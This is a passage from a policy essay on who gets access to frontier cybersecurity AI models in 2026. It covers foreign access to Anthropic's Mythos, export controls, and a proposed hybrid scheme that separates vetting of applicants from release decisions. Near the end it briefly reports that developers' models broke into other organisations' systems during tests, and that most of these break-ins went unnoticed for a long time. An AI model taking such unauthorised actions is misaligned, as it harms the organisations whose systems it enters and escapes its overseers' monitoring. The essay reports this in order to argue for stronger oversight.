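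This defence has a limit, because a patient with no assigned doctor, or an incapable one, is everyone's responsibility. The United States could therefore put Northfield ahead of a similar hospital in Munich, which has a capable state to protect it, but could not ignore the one in Zambia. Munich in June is the hard case, because Germany had the engineers to protect its hospitals, but American companies held the best tool and an American official stopped Anthropic from supplying it. Dividing the work of protection between states is fair only if each can get what it needs to do its share.

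The last of the three principles is the easiest for a government to accept, and even by that standard, much of what happened in 2026 was wrong.

### Who got access abroad

Britain did best. Its AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview in April, and some British financial institutions had access by the end of May.

The EU had to press for access to Anthropic's Mythos. In May, Cyber Daily reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access, although OpenAI had already offered its own cyber model. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that month to demand access for ENISA. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted access too, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The Europeans complained that Mythos had found flaws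 in software their banks relied on and that no European institution could see those flaws.

That complaint is weaker than it sounds, because software makers normally keep unpatched flaws secret from customers in every country to prevent leaks. The banks had a better argument for being able to scan the software they had written themselves.

On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Glasswing. The next day Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion to about 150 more organisations. Durán's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* lists their home countries, citing the Financial Times. The countries named were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, as well as eight European countries, India, Japan and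 South Korea. NATO was also on the list. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model* reported that Canada's AI minister had confirmed that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had access.

The export directive came ten days later. ENISA was still negotiating the terms of its offer and lost it. Some organisations with the older Mythos Preview kept it, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June, more than 100 organisations benefited (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). All of them were American. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

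ENISA waited until September for access. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they do not explain most of the delay, and neither the company nor the government has said what does. OpenAI was much faster. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had Astra within about a week of its release. The comparison slightly favors OpenAI, because Anthropic has never put Mythos 5 on general sale. Being foreign was also not the only reason an agency might wait a long time, since CISA, the American government's own cybersecurity agency, did not get full access to Mythos Preview until June.

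ENISA has since shown that it can use such models. It used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and fixes for all four are now public, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026). In a November review that used several companies' models to check 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 suspected flaws, about the same rate that security firms report when they check Anthropic's findings.

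NATO's access is larger. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described work with the alliance's communications agency through which NATO's core institutions get access to advanced cybersecurity models. Those institutions have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. Tucker's (2026) *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* reports that NATO operators also built AI agents with OpenAI's help in a November exercise. This work protects the alliance's own networks, so a hospital in Portugal or Albania benefits only indirectly.

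Lower-income countries have received very little access that is publicly known. The Financial Times named only one, India, and no countries in Africa or Latin America. The poorest country on OpenAI's published list is Ukraine, whose digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. These lists are incomplete, so other lower-income countries may have access.

Defenders in other countries have the patches, the products on general sale and the public application forms. When Anthropic widened access in August, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a short bulletin from Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, reported the news and mentioned the $35 million in credits for open-source projects. Those credits may do more for poorer countries than a few extra places would, since many of their public services run on free software. Beyond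 the credits, price is a serious obstacle. At Mythos Preview's rates, a weekly scan would cost an American or a Zambian hospital $32,500 a year, which is more than 20 times the average Zambian's annual income.

### Building or borrowing another model

Several governments concluded in June that they should depend less on American companies. The European Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package, including a law to build up computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including the defence firms BAE Systems and Babcock said they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to RUSI. The French bank BNP Paribas was already working with Mistral, a Paris AI company, on an alternative to Mythos.

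None of these plans could produce a rival to Mythos in time for this head start, or probably the next. The London think tank Chatham House judged that the next advance on this scale was unlikely to come from outside the United States or China (*In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). A home-grown model six months behind would still be useful as insurance, because no foreign official could switch it off.

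Chinese open-weight models already offer the same insurance for the price of the computers to run them. Hugging Face turned to one during a break-in. RUSI reports that Singapore is building its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen models, and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Countries in those regions have their own models, such as Latam-GPT, but these are mainly for regional languages. For the Zambian firm that wrote the records system, a Chinese model is probably the most capable tool it can get without anyone's permission.

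Some Americans worry about this for reasons that have little to do with fairness. In June, Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, warned in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that allies would not adopt American AI if Washington kept restricting it without notice. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

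So far the customers have stayed. NATO and ENISA were using American models more in November than in June. They may have had no better choice, and a government can buy American models this year while paying for a replacement. Ferren's argument is also a better reason to treat Canada well than to treat Zambia well, because losing Zambian customers would cost American companies almost nothing.

### What the remedies would cost the United States

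| Remedy | What people abroad gain | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shared patches | Fixes for common software, including old versions | Engineers' time; adversaries get the fixes too |
| Written reasons | A chance to correct mistakes and reapply | Staff time; some reasons may hint at secret intelligence |
| Reserved places for national response teams | A tool for local software | Fewer places for Americans; more logins to steal |
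| An international allocator | A share in drawing up the list | Sole control of the list |

Shared patches are the cheapest remedy and would help the most people. A gatekeeper could require everyone with early access to release fixes to all users at the same time, and to cover old versions that many people still run. In 2017 Microsoft had a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry that worked on Windows XP, which it no longer supported, but it gave the patch only to customers who paid for extended support until the attack had begun. Such a rule would close some of American spy agencies' ways into foreign networks, but they already lose access this way whenever a company fixes its product.

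A trade dispute over shrimp suggests that a state can give foreigners written reasons for a refusal without giving up its policy. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges found that American officials had refused countries without a hearing, written reasons or any review. The United States changed its procedures, kept its restrictions, and won when Malaysia challenged them again in 2001. A hospital refused access could not rely on that ruling, because trade law has an exception for national security. In ENISA's case, the EU would have known whether to press Anthropic or Washington if it had been given even a sentence on why the terms took three months to agree.

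**Reserved places** would help with software that nobody on the American list uses. If a programme of 200 organisations set aside 20 places for national or regional response teams, a Zambian team could scan the records system and pass its findings to the local firm. A government might use the model to attack someone, but a country's wealth is a poor guide to that risk. Kenya's national response team belongs to the telecoms regulator, while Canada's cyber centre is part of an intelligence agency that may legally hack foreign targets. An American gatekeeper could reasonably trust an ally's intelligence agency more than the regulator of a country it knows less well, but it should not treat the regulator as the riskier applicant just because the country is poor. The gatekeeper could also start teams in reserved places on a scanning service that reports flaws without writing exploits.

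**An international allocator** would give foreigners the most say and would be the hardest to set up. The closest precedent is COVAX, the scheme that shared out Covid-19 vaccines. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Rich countries had bought up much of the early supply, and India, home of COVAX's main supplier, held back exports when its own cases surged. An allocator of AI access would own no models, so it would similarly depend on the United States.

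The United States would probably refuse to give up the power to stop a dangerous model, and has good reason to keep it. It could more easily promise response teams in allied and poorer countries 30 days' notice before cutting off their access, unless the team itself is the source of the danger. Under that promise, ENISA and the Canadian cyber centre would have received the 12 June directive as a warning, and the government would have lifted it before it took effect.

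## Splitting the vetting of applicants from the release decision

Thirty days' notice would limit a government's power to cut off access, but the government could still test the models, write the rules, check the applicants and hear their complaints itself. These jobs require different knowledge, so a law could give them to different bodies.

### The argument for dividing the work

A developer knows its own model best, while a government laboratory can compare models from several companies. Security engineers can tell whether Northfield's logins are safe, and elected representatives have the best claim to decide whether hospitals or banks should take priority. A single body doing all of these jobs would probably do some of them badly.

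Dividing the work also makes favouritism harder to hide. Companies that want to prevent fraud have one employee approve an invoice and another send the payment, so that a thief needs an accomplice. Suppose a developer wants its best customer, a payment company, to have a place that should go to Northfield. If the developer both vets applicants and decides who gets access, it can refuse Northfield in one line. If an outside team vets applicants under a published rule that puts hospitals first, the developer has to persuade the team to fail Northfield and write down a false reason, which Northfield can dispute.

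James Madison defended the separation of powers on similar grounds in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), arguing that each branch of government needs the means and the motive to resist the others. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies a smaller version within American agencies, where staff who investigate or prosecute a case generally may not help decide it after a formal hearing.

On practical grounds, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that closed access can leave defence dependent on a company's private choices, with results that nobody else can reproduce.

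### Who does which job

The table shows who does each job in three real schemes and in a hypothetical hybrid that Congress would set up. The Glasswing column describes the project at its launch, and the next-to-last column covers only the text of the June order.

| Job | Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber | Executive Order 14409 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Developer | Developer | Government (NSA director) | Government laboratory |
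| Release timing | Developer | Developer | Developer, after up to 30 days of government access | Developer, within limits set by law |
| Eligibility rules | Developer | Developer | Developer and government choose partners together | Independent board, following priorities set by Congress |
| Credential checks | Developer | Developer and its contractor | Nobody named | Teams accredited by an industry group |
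| Monitoring | Developer | Developer | Nobody named | Developer, with logs open to the auditor |
| Revocation | Developer | Developer | Nobody named | Developer or government at once, then review by the appeals panel |
| Appeals | None published | None published | None | Independent panel |
| Audit | None published | None published | None | Independent auditor |

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how many defenders to admit, yet they divided responsibility in almost the same way, because OpenAI published criteria but kept nearly every job for itself. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government evaluators in the United States and Britain (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026) and plans a Frontier Risk Council of outside experts (OpenAI, *Strengthening cyber resilience*). The council can only advise, and the evaluators cannot overrule the company.

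The June order takes the decision about the danger threshold away from developers but leaves five of the eight jobs unassigned. Choosing partners together does not divide the work either, because both sides do the same job. If a partner turned out to be a front company, each side could say it had relied on the other.

### What recent proposals assign

*Differential access* means steering dangerous capabilities towards defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes three versions. A developer would promote low-risk capabilities widely, control the distribution of medium-risk ones and give certain defenders priority, and deny high-risk ones by default while still letting a few defenders prepare. The developer decides which version to use and whom to serve.

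After Glasswing began, IAPS argued in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* for a larger government role, on the grounds that developers design their programmes without seeing the classified intelligence that shows who is under threat. Federal agencies and infrastructure operators also seemed less involved than large technology firms. Both points support consulting officials about threats, but neither requires officials to approve individual applicants.

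OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, would have governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer them to customers, and users to secure the systems they each control. Stronger public institutions would test models before deployment and support independent assessments. OpenAI's earlier blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the leading federal role. These duties could make everyone safer, but Northfield could fulfil its own duties and still be refused a model.

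In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) uses "vetting" to mean testing models, not checking applicants. Sexton wants Congress to make the tests mandatory and raise CAISI's funding from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. Either CAISI would judge each model, or the government would license private auditors to verify developers' safety claims. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, takes the second approach. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

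Sexton noticed that under the bill, the auditor reports and the secretary acts, but nobody is required to decide before release whether to block the model. In the memo, Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get models first, but doesn't explain who would choose them.

Rasser treats building an evaluator and giving someone the power to act on its findings as separate problems. Officials act on unchecked claims when they have no evaluator, and they use export controls when they lack a more suitable power. Rasser's remedies escalate from a patch for a narrow jailbreak to tighter access and more logging, and then to an emergency order for an acute threat. The hybrid borrows this approach and Sexton's priority for defenders, and adds a way to choose those defenders.

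### How the United States vets people who handle pathogens

Laboratories that handle anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous pathogens, which US law calls *select agents*, already work under a system that separates vetting from the release decision. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress passed a law in 2002 that keeps select agents from anyone the government has not approved. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page and the regulations describe the approval process.

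1. A laboratory registers with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the health department, or with a similar agency in the agriculture department. The two agencies also carry out inspections.
2. The laboratory's responsible official names each person who needs access.
3. That person sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, not to the agency.
4. The FBI compares its records with a list of disqualifying facts and reports to the agency.
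5. The agency decides. Its approval lasts three years at most.

The FBI can search criminal, immigration and intelligence records, but it does not judge whether a laboratory's freezers are secure. It also has little discretion, because the law disqualifies specific groups, such as fugitives, people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and anyone in the country unlawfully. An FBI employee who disliked an applicant's politics would have to falsify a record to refuse them on these grounds. The FBI has more room for judgement when it refuses someone on suspicion of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

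The Federal Select Agent Program reported that at the end of 2024 it covered 230 laboratories and other registered organisations and 8,902 approved people. It granted 4,210 approvals that year and barred 18 people, seven of them for being in the country unlawfully. So few refusals could mean that the rules deter people who would fail, or that laboratories screen them out first. The figures cannot show how many dangerous people the check would catch.

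The system was slow to start. In November 2003 the FBI had 3,855 applications waiting, after its team shrank from 18 people to nine and its capacity fell from 1,200 checks a month to 500. Clearing them at that rate would have taken almost eight months, longer than Glasswing's estimated head start of 143 days. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that by June 2004 only 401 were waiting and the FBI was routinely finishing checks within 45 days.

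Appeals are the weakest part. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* section, a refused person has 180 days to appeal in writing, and a laboratory refused registration has 30. The health secretary decides the appeal, although the secretary's own department made the refusal. The rule sets no deadline for a decision, and the person stays barred in the meantime. The decision counts as "final agency action", which usually lets the applicant go to federal court. An older version of the rule forwarded appeals that depended on the attorney general's finding to the attorney general, who oversees the FBI. Neither version sends appeals to anyone outside the government.

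Several features of the Federal Select Agent Program would suit AI access. A scientist approved at one laboratory can work at another without a second check, so one check could serve applicants to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Laboratories can request a faster check for a public-health emergency, and the government must answer in writing. The agencies also publish how quickly they finish their work. In 2025 they issued 164 inspection reports, 88% of them within 30 business days, according to the program.

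But the programme never has to ration access, because approving one scientist doesn't prevent it from approving another, so it doesn't help with choosing between Northfield and the payment company. It is also small, whereas OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, each of which could have many users. The FBI assesses foreigners only if they are in the United States with a valid visa, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. An AI programme with that rule would exclude nearly every defender abroad.

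### Northfield's application under the hybrid

Suppose Congress has passed the hybrid law, which gives priority to organisations whose failure could kill people. An independent board, with members from hospitals, utilities, open-source projects and foreign response teams, publishes criteria for applying that priority and reserves 20 places for hospital networks. The board never sees applicants' names. A computer assigns each applicant at random to an accredited security team, which checks the applicant much as FIRST's sponsors visit new members.

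| Day | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Northfield sends one form describing its software, its four security staff and its patching record | None |
| 7 | The vetting team refuses, writing that nobody watches Northfield's systems at night | 7 days |
| 10 | Northfield appeals and encloses a contract with a monitoring company | 14 days |
| 20 | The appeals panel reverses the refusal | 10 days |
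| 21 | The developer opens Northfield's account | 1 day |
| 40 | The developer suspends the account after it probes a computer that Northfield does not own | Reasons within 3 days |
| 42 | Northfield removes the address, which a technician had included by mistake, and regains access | Panel review within 5 days |
| 60 | The auditor examines a sample of refusals | Every 60 days |

The vetting team missed the contract because Northfield's parent charity had signed it. While the appeal was pending, Northfield could use a scanning service on the appointment software it had written itself. It then got one of the 20 places because only 16 were taken. If more hospital networks had qualified than there were places, the law would have required a lottery rather than letting anyone choose among them.

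The mistake lengthened Northfield's wait from eight days to 21 days, about 15% of a 143-day head start.

On day 60 the auditor draws 200 refused applications at random. In 30 of them, the vetting teams overlooked a contract in another organisation's name. Only eight of those 30 applicants had appealed, so the teams reopen the other 22 cases with 83 days of the head start left. Unlike appeals, an audit can also help applicants who gave up or didn't know how to complain.

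### The hybrid and the earlier disputes

Glasswing's record is the best argument against a divided system. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the firms without access, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. The number exploited did not change, so the study found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers.

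Anthropic chose those firms on its own, and they used the model well. However, Mosk's comparison measures what access did for those firms, so it cannot show whether hospitals or banks would have gained as much. Chinese and Russian firms may also differ from American ones in ways besides access. Still, a hybrid that took six months to admit its first defender would have done worse than Anthropic's list. The early FBI backlog suggests that such a delay could easily happen unless the vetting teams start work well before the law takes effect.

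The hybrid stops the developer from favoring its own customers in admissions. The developer can still suspend a competitor's account, so the panel reviews suspensions as well as refusals. As in an industry group, reviewers should not vet their employers' competitors.

Moving responsibility for the danger threshold from the NSA to a civilian laboratory would reduce the influence of an agency that also breaks into networks. Rasser would staff the new evaluator partly with people on loan from the NSA, who should have no part in choosing which defenders receive the capability. The agency could still warn a vetting team that an applicant was a front for foreign hackers. A refused company could not answer a warning it had never seen, so at least one member of the appeals panel would need clearance to examine the evidence.

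People abroad would gain the least from the hybrid. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a June paper on Africa's position, found no African organisation in the Mythos programme and argued that African governments could do nothing to change that. Seats on the board and reserved places would let people abroad be heard. But the hybrid would rest on an American statute, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) stresses that foreigners can lose access they already have. The hybrid's review of suspensions would help them only if it also bound the Commerce Department. Mosk, whose results favour early access, also concluded that restricted release makes software security unequal between firms in different countries.

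### Where a divided system can fail

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify who is responsible for the result. Suppose a thief steals a Northfield login and uses the model to break into a water utility. The vetting team can say that the logins were safe on the day it checked them, the developer can say that it relied on the vetting team, the board can say that it only wrote the criteria, and the laboratory can say that it only measured the model.

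ENISA's largely unexplained wait for Mythos 5 shows that two bodies are enough to cause this problem. Intermediaries can add another layer. OpenAI's April plan, summarised in TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, would also give access to industry partners that protect many smaller organisations.

Thompson wanted to judge people by what they personally contributed, rather than blame whoever is at the top or blame everyone equally. The law creating the hybrid could make this easier by naming one official for each job and requiring that person to sign each decision. It could also require one office to answer all applicants' letters, so that Northfield would not have to work out which of five bodies had mishandled its application.

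Requiring approval from several bodies also gives each of them a veto. Suppose three bodies each had to approve every applicant, and each wrongly refused 5% of honest ones at random. Together they would refuse about 14% of honest applicants. In the earlier example, that is 1,412 of the 9,900, compared with 495 if one body decided. Fewer attackers would get in, which might justify the extra refusals for the strongest models. The hybrid avoids most of the problem by letting only the vetting team reject individual applicants, while the other bodies rule on models and criteria.

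The developer keeps a veto because it can refuse to release the model at all. A law that forced a company to supply a tool it considered too dangerous would be hard to defend. A milder rule would require the developer to give the panel a written reason before turning away an approved applicant.

People may also treat a passed check as permission for whatever the applicant does next. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, warned that being admitted by a vendor does not show that a company is ready to use cyber AI. The anthrax letters are an extreme example of trust in credentials. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist whose job was to work with anthrax. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later judged the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. An identity and criminal record check would probably not have stopped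 someone in that position, so the select agent rules also require laboratories to log who enters.

Monitoring is therefore at least as important as vetting, and developers have a mixed record at it. Their models have recently broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the developers did not notice most of these break-ins until long afterwards. In *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) blamed this on inadequate monitoring. The break-ins happened in the developers' own experiments, so they do not show how well the companies monitor customers, but they are still a good reason to let an auditor examine the logs.

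Collusion could undo the separation. Sexton warned that auditors paid by AI companies might become rubber stamps, and a vetting team that depended on a developer for work would have the same incentive. A similar problem arose in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The hybrid could likewise pay its vetting teams from a fund to which every developer contributed.

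Random assignment would do less to prevent favoritism in a small profession where everyone knows everyone. If the board, the panel and the vetting teams all hired from the same four companies, those companies could influence decisions without bribing anyone. Rasser proposes a waiting period for people moving between the evaluator and the industry, though a long wait would discourage some of the best engineers from applying.

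Finally, the two jobs may be separate in name only. The GPT-5.6 partner list may be an example, since accounts differ on whether the government approved the names or OpenAI only shared them. An official who receives a list of accepted companies can spot a bad admission but not a wrongful refusal, because the refused applicants are not on it. To act as a real check, the official would need all the applications, enough time to read them, and the power to change the result.

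Outsiders could test whether these bodies check one another, without seeing any secrets, if each body published how often it had changed another's decision. If officials had received 40 lists of applicants and altered none, either the developers had chosen almost perfectly or the officials had not read the lists closely. The count could still mislead if officials phoned a developer beforehand and told it which names to submit, so the law would also have to require both sides to record every conversation about a named applicant and give the record to the auditor.
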